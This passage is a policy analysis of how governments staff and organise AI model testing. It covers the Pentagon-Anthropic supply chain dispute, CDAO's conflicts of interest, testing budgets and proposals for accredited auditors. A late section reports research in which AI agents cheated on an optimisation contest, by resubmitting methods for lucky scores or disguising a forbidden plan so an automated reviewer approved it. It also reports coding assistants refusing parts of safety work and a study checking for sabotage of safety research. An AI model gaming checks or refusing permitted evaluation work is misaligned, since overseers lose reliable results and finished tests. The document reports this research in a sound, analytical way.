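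In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses a court opinion to describe what followed. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

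Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company argued the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

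Each side's position is understandable. A commander does not want to depend on a tool whose maker can forbid a lawful mission, and Congress, not a company, makes the law. But a model can be too unreliable for a lawful use, and the company that built it may know its weaknesses best.

The dispute concerned permission, so no test could have settled it, but it still affects testing. While a contract forbids a use, the Pentagon does not need evidence that the model is safe for it. Once the ban is removed, only the department's own checks can keep the model from being used that way. The January strategy applied this change generally by redefining responsible AI to require models without usage limits that could restrict lawful military work. The same document stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Pentagon thus took on more of the assurance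 work while most of its Responsible AI posts were empty.

Removing a supplier also makes much of the existing evidence useless. If an intelligence unit has spent months learning where Claude makes mistakes in its reports, it has to start again with the replacement, even if the software lets it switch models in an afternoon. The 180 days ran out in early September 2026, nine months before the assessment framework is due.

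Testers can also lose access, since a company suing its customer has less reason to share technical details with it. But in spring 2026, parts of the government were studying Anthropic's newest model, Mythos Preview, while the Pentagon was removing the company's older ones. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had the model while the White House was still negotiating wider access.

### A reserve of cleared experts

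The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to be able to call on outside experts in a crisis. In its paper *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, Jacqueline Viteznik proposes a standing pool of AI specialists from companies and universities. They would get security clearances in advance so that they could start work at short notice.

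The June 2026 presidential memorandum already orders a similar reserve. Viteznik objects that the reserve has no dedicated money and that a later president could drop it, so she wants Congress to create one by law. She also proposes AI careers in every service, pay above the normal federal limits, and scholarships for students who agree to work for the government afterwards.

She does not discuss the drawbacks of a reserve, but some are easy to foresee. Conflicts of interest would be more serious than at the civilian testing bodies, because many reservists would still work for the companies whose models they had to judge. University researchers would have fewer conflicts, though they may know less about the newest systems. Also, if a new model suddenly made cyberattacks much easier, as Mythos did, AI companies would need their security experts just when the government called them up.

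A reserve would be less help with routine testing. An expert who arrives for six weeks can help investigate a dangerous failure, but won't be there to test each new version of a model and remember what went wrong with the last one. A reserve would be most useful to a permanent team that could give reservists work straight away. To have such a team, the Pentagon would first have to fill its vacancies, so Viteznik's proposals on pay and careers may matter more than the reserve.

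### Who the testers should answer to

Section 1533 puts the head of CDAO in charge of assessing AI models. CDAO describes its mission as speeding up the adoption of AI and "taking calculated risks". It also runs the Maven Smart System, which very probably counts as a major system. The head of CDAO will therefore be responsible for Maven's success while leading the team that writes the standards for judging it.

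The act repeats this problem at the next level down. The Secretary must consider organisations' expertise and "equities", meaning their stake in the field, when choosing which ones lead on particular uses of AI. An organisation with a stake in a system knows what the system needs to do, but it also has more to lose from a bad result. The act's list of team members includes the services' purchasing chiefs but not the operational test office.

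There are good arguments for keeping testers close to the people who build and buy AI. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers early in weapons programmes and test repeatedly as designs change. That advice especially suits AI, because a supplier may update a model several times a year. An outside office that starts testing only at the end of development might spend months on a version that nobody uses any more. It might also struggle to get data from programme staff who see it as an opponent.

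Testers can start early without sharing a boss with the buyer. CDAO's engineers could test continuously and help developers fix what they find. The operational test office could then repeat a sample of the tests on the riskiest systems and report the results to Congress. Testing would stay fast, and CDAO would have less reason to set easy tests if it knew the other office might repeat them.

A House subcommittee's proposals in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would add to both sides of CDAO's conflict of interest. CDAO would be responsible for a framework that covers both the rapid deployment of models and their security and governance. The proposals would also create a programme for reporting AI failures across the Pentagon, which would give outsiders reports to compare with CDAO's own assessments.

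Legal independence has limits too. The operational test office has reported directly to the Secretary and Congress for four decades, but it still lost most of its staff through a single memo. The Secretary could add the office to the section 1533 team without a new law, because the act lets him include any part of the department he thinks appropriate. But the office has 45 civilian posts and 173 weapons programmes to oversee, so it would have few people to send.

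## What the cases share and which lessons carry over to AI

The eight organisations in these cases found their people, leaders and buyers in different places, and met different opponents.

| Organisation | Where its people came from | Who led it | Who resisted | Who buys for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Command | The NSA, then the four armed services | One officer who also runs the NSA | Service chiefs, over staff; intelligence agencies, over some operations | The command controls its budget, but the Army and Air Force run its biggest programmes |
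| Space Force | Mostly the Air Force | Its own chief, who for eight months also led Space Command | The Air Force until 2018; later some state governors | Its own buyers, including the Space Development Agency |
| Britain's National Cyber Force | The Ministry of Defence, GCHQ and MI6 | One commander with two superiors | Nobody in public | It relies on its partners for technology |
| Germany's cyber service | Existing military units | Its own chief | Nobody prominent in public | Normally a civilian agency |
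| China's Strategic Support Force | Departments of the old high command | Its own commander | Nobody in public, though its branches stayed separate | Not public |
| AISI | Companies, universities and GCHQ | Two joint directors | The White House, briefly, over access to models | Probably its parent department |
| CAISSI | Its own hires, with help from other agencies | The head of NIST, in an acting role | Officials who reportedly pushed out a director for having worked at Anthropic | Probably NIST and the Commerce Department |
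| The Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) | The Joint AI Center, which it replaced | A head who both promotes AI and leads its assessment | Anthropic, over contract terms | The office for Maven, the services for their own systems |

The military bodies mostly began with people who already worked for the government, while AISI recruited heavily from outside. Few of the eight bodies can buy everything they need without another organisation's help. The cases are few and differ in many ways, so each lesson for AI seems less secure when compared with the case that fits it worst.

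### Careers for specialists

Cyber Command's experience is the best argument for giving specialists careers of their own. The armed services spent up to three years qualifying an operator, then often moved the person to other work or lost them to industry. In *Building the Future U.S. Cyber Force*, Lonergan and Montgomery (2025) doubt that the special forces model, in which each service trains its own people, would fix this. Separate training makes sense for Navy SEALs and Army Rangers, who need different skills because they fight in different places, but breaking into a network takes much the same skills in every service.

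In AI testing, the engineering needed to get the best performance out of a model is similar for chemistry and hacking, but a chemistry test also needs chemists. If Lonergan and Montgomery are right about cyber operators, a government should probably gather its machine-learning engineers in one place. The chemists could stay in their own agencies and help when a test needs them.

AISI is the best counterexample to the lesson about careers. It gives many of its senior people 24-month appointments, yet it has hired more than 100 technical staff in three years. It can do this because its recruits arrive trained and can go back to industry. A specialist who spent ten years in government might also lose touch with how companies build new models. An AI institute probably needs a permanent core of people who remember earlier tests, and can fill many other posts with people who stay for two or three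 years.

### The value of a longer tour

Tour length matters more to Cyber Command than to an AI institute. If training takes L months of a T-month tour, the productive share of the tour is (T − L)/T. For example, if training took 18 months, half of a 36-month tour would be productive, compared with three-quarters of a 72-month tour.

The effect on recruiting is larger than those shares suggest. To keep 100 trained operators at work, a force with 36-month tours needs 200 people and has to replace about 67 of them a year. With 72-month tours, it needs about 133 people and replaces 22 a year. Doubling the tour cuts the number of people to train each year by two-thirds. At $220,000 each, the bottom of the services' range, the annual training bill would fall from about $15 million to $5 million. This assumes that everyone completes the training and the tour, and it ignores improvement with practice,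 which would make long tours even more valuable.

Suppose an engineer from an AI company needs three months to learn an institute's tools and rules. On a 24-month appointment, the engineer would be productive for about 88 percent of the time. Extending the appointment to 48 months would raise that share only to about 94 percent. The institute would recruit about half as often and keep more knowledge of its earlier tests, but it would gain little working time.

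### How far $10 million goes

CAISI's $10 million would pay for about 28 engineers, or 24 people if a quarter of them were senior researchers who cost $600,000 each. Any spending on computing would lower both numbers.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an idea of how much work those engineers could do. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested the OpenAI model for biological dangers in 15 working days, from receiving access on 26 October to delivering its final report on 13 November. If CAISSI divided 28 engineers into four teams of seven, each responsible for one kind of danger, and each team also took 15 working days per model, a team could test about 17 models a year. That estimate leaves no time for holidays, writing new tests or answering questions from Congress.

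### Borrowing staff, and giving them back

Cyber Command and the NSA began sharing a leader without agreed terms for ending that arrangement. When Congress created the Space Force, it allowed one officer to lead both the new service and Space Command for no more than a year. General Raymond, who held both posts, gave up Space Command after eight months.

Britain's National Cyber Force can do without such terms, since it has no public plan to leave GCHQ. An AI testing body has more reason to plan for separation, because the organisation that lends it staff may also want to promote AI or use it for spying. The terms could be fairly simple. They should specify how long the loan lasts, who pays, who keeps any tests the borrowed staff write, and who decides when both organisations need the same person.

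CAISI now has the opposite problem. Its staff report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News, so it is lending people without published terms.

### What rivals keep

Older organisations tend to keep whatever the law doesn't require them to give up. The Army kept its space brigade, the spy satellites stayed outside the Space Force, and the services kept their cyber operators.

Voluntary access can work well for years and still fail when a government most needs it. At first, it worked well for AISI. AI companies gave it their unreleased models although no law required them to, partly because they wanted to learn about flaws before release. But in September 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI.

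No law protects even CAISI's existence. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to put the centre into law and authorise funding for it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill. If enacted, it would make it harder for a Commerce Secretary to change the centre's mission by announcement. But Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill, and companies would still control access to their models unless the law said otherwise.

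However, law can't make people cooperate. Xi Jinping ordered China's space and cyber units into one force, but they kept working separately for eight years.

### Money and the people to spend it

In fiscal 2024, Cyber Command gained control over about $2 billion of acquisitions (Lonergan and Montgomery's figure) before it had the staff to make its systems work together. The Space Development Agency could sign contracts quickly, but it committed billions of dollars before its laser links had worked as planned. Skilled buyers also need evidence that a product works before they commit to it.

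An AI testing body spends most of its money on salaries, so hiring authority matters more to it than purchasing authority. IFP's larger budget for CAISSI includes roughly $71 million for staff, which would pay for about 200 technical people. AISI took three years to hire half that number, even with unusual pay and an exemption from open competition. If Congress gave CAISSI the whole sum at once, the centre would probably struggle to spend it well. A budget that grew over several years, along with rules that allow faster hiring, would be more useful.

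### Where the comparison with the military fails

A general can order troops not to use one of the military's own weapons if it seems too dangerous, but an AI evaluator usually can't block the use of a system, because a private company owns it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, AISI found in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 was the world's most capable model on individual cyber tasks. OpenAI still released a version to the public, relying on safeguards to block dangerous uses. That decision may have been reasonable, but AISI could not have stopped it.

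Evaluators can still influence a company that wants to listen. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with one layer of protection switched off, the model rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw may never have endangered the public, but the fix added a second layer of protection.

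Competition for staff is also harder in AI. Private firms offered military cyber operators two or three times their pay, while some of AISI's staff have turned down packages worth millions of dollars. If a $4 million package covered four years, it would pay about five times AISI's top technical salary each year. Raising AISI's salaries would narrow that gap but not close it. The military can also require people to serve for several years after training, whereas AISI's engineers can leave.

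Models also change faster than military organisations can plan. OpenAI gave SecureBio updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra 11 days after first giving it access, which left a week to finish the report. The Pentagon has until June 2027 to write its standard framework for assessing models. A force that expects to use the same satellites for five years can organise its training around them. An AI institute needs people who can rewrite a test at short notice, and standing agreements with developers so that it doesn't have to negotiate access for every release.

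The most important difference is that a military command should obey lawful orders, while an evaluator has to be free to report what its superiors don't want to hear. One advantage of the dual hat is that one person can settle disputes quickly, but this could be a disadvantage in AI testing. Someone in charge of both testing a model and promoting it could settle a conflict between the two aims without anyone outside the office finding out.

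Secrecy makes such conflicts harder to detect. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that federal agencies were sued in September over how little they had disclosed about their testing of frontier models. A military command can often justify hiding its methods from an enemy, but people have little reason to trust the findings of an evaluator that hides everything.

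### Can AI do the evaluators' work?

AI might relieve some of the staff shortage. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in small models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one powerful chip, checked the score and tried again.

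For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven. The agents took the lead after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest favoured the agents. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their lead may have been luck. But each agent cost only about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. At $4 an hour, the $350,000 that CAISSI would spend on one engineer could keep ten agents running day and night for a year, although the chips for their experiments would cost extra.

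Fixing a model's faults is mainly the developer's job, but some of an evaluator's work is similar. An agent could search for ways past a model's safeguards, or adjust the software around it to see how well the model can perform. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls these "number-go-up tasks", which even an untrusted AI can do because anyone can check the result. People still have to decide which numbers are worth improving.

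They also have to watch for cheating. Chen and colleagues caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In a few, it disguised a forbidden plan so that the automated reviewer would approve it. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but the agents made little effort to avoid detection. A public body would need a stricter check before telling a company that its model was safe.

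AI models are much less reliable when the work calls for judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher. Most models did little better than chance. The margin of error was about ten percentage points either way, so the test can't rank the models precisely, but it gives an institute little reason to let AI choose which dangers to study.

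Mistakes in this kind of work are also hard to notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), whose authors include AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, argues that human approval is poor evidence that an AI system has done such research correctly. For example, an AI assistant might wrongly treat a suspicious result as a harmless software fault. A second human analyst might disagree, but a hundred copies of the assistant could all make the same mistake.

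An institute also has to consider whether an AI assistant would undermine its work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues examined four frontier models acting as coding assistants inside an AI company and report no confirmed sabotage of safety research. Two of the models often refused to engage with some of the safety work, and refusals like these could leave an institute's test unfinished. The best assistants also usually come from the companies under test. An institute could use one company's model to help test another's, but it would still need people who can do the work without either model.

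For now, AI could help 28 engineers run many more tests, but it would not give them the experience to decide what to test or the authority to defend an unwelcome result.

### A civilian institute

A civilian institute such as AISI or CAISI can publish its findings and work with foreign partners more easily than a spy agency can. It can study biological and chemical dangers as well as cyberattacks, and its staff can move between government and industry. Its main weakness is that it depends on ministers for its mission and on companies for access.

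The European Union has tried to improve access through rules for developers. Under the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" should give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Britain or the United States could adopt a similar rule without designing a new agency, but it would have to specify how much access evaluators get and for how long.

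### A unit inside an intelligence agency

An intelligence agency such as the NSA could begin difficult cyber tests quickly because it already has the hackers and secure buildings. But it also has an interest in exploiting the flaws a model finds, and few outsiders can check its work.

Mingyan Liu's plan for outside assessors, published by the Federation of American Scientists, would address the second drawback. Liu compares it to FedRAMP, the programme through which the government checks cloud services before its agencies use them. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for "trusted partners", because the June 2026 order doesn't specify who qualifies. Published criteria would limit the government's ability to reward its friends with early access, and the tests themselves could stay secret.

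### A military test office

A military test office can study a model where people will use it, with real equipment and trained users. The Pentagon can also refuse to buy a system that fails, which gives the office a power that civilian institutes lack. These advantages make it the best of the four designs for deciding whether a model is reliable enough to help a commander choose targets.

It is poorly suited to judging a public release. A model may be harmless in a supply office and still help a criminal attack a hospital, and a military buyer has no particular reason to test for that. The testing office also needs protection from the people whose projects it assesses, and the cuts of 2025 show that reporting directly to the Secretary of Defense is not enough protection.

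### Accredited outside evaluators

Private evaluators could take on much of the routine work. The six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. But the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January.

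In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether even Anthropic's approach to allowing independent evaluations will produce meaningful oversight. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that such evaluations can be useful, but a developer that dislikes a report might not invite the same evaluator again.

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors who meet minimum standards. Developers that joined would pay a fee to help fund the system, and the clearinghouse would assign each one an auditor. Because developers would not choose their own auditors, the auditors would have less reason to please them.

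Garcia and Siegel Singh favour private auditors partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. Their clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so it could have the same problem. An administration could press it to accredit friendly firms or assign a lenient auditor to a favoured company. The fee is also optional, so the developer that most needs an audit could stay out. Congress could prevent that by making audits compulsory. According to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, although lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do.

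Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* would pay for assessments from a shared fund run by an independent non-profit. To qualify, evaluators would need a record of testing AI systems and strong security. The fund would be more independent of the White House than a federal clearinghouse. But the companies could stop contributing after a bad report unless the law required them to pay.

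Either system could also give people false confidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what they should. A companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. For instance, a company might use a certificate from a weak audit to defend itself after an accident.

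Outside firms would also have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the government. *Ecosystem requirements*, from the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, calls the supply of qualified auditors the "linchpin" of good evaluation. Private firms can pay more than CAISI, so they might attract people who would never work for the government, but they might also hire away some of the people who do.

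Even with a good clearinghouse, the government would need its own testers to tell whether the auditors were competent. Suppose the six companies each released four major models per year. At SecureBio's pace, a government team covering one kind of danger would need 360 working days, more than a year's work, to test all 24. If accredited auditors did the main tests and the team repeated a quarter of them, the team would need 90 days. It could spend the rest of the year writing harder tests and investigating results that didn't match.
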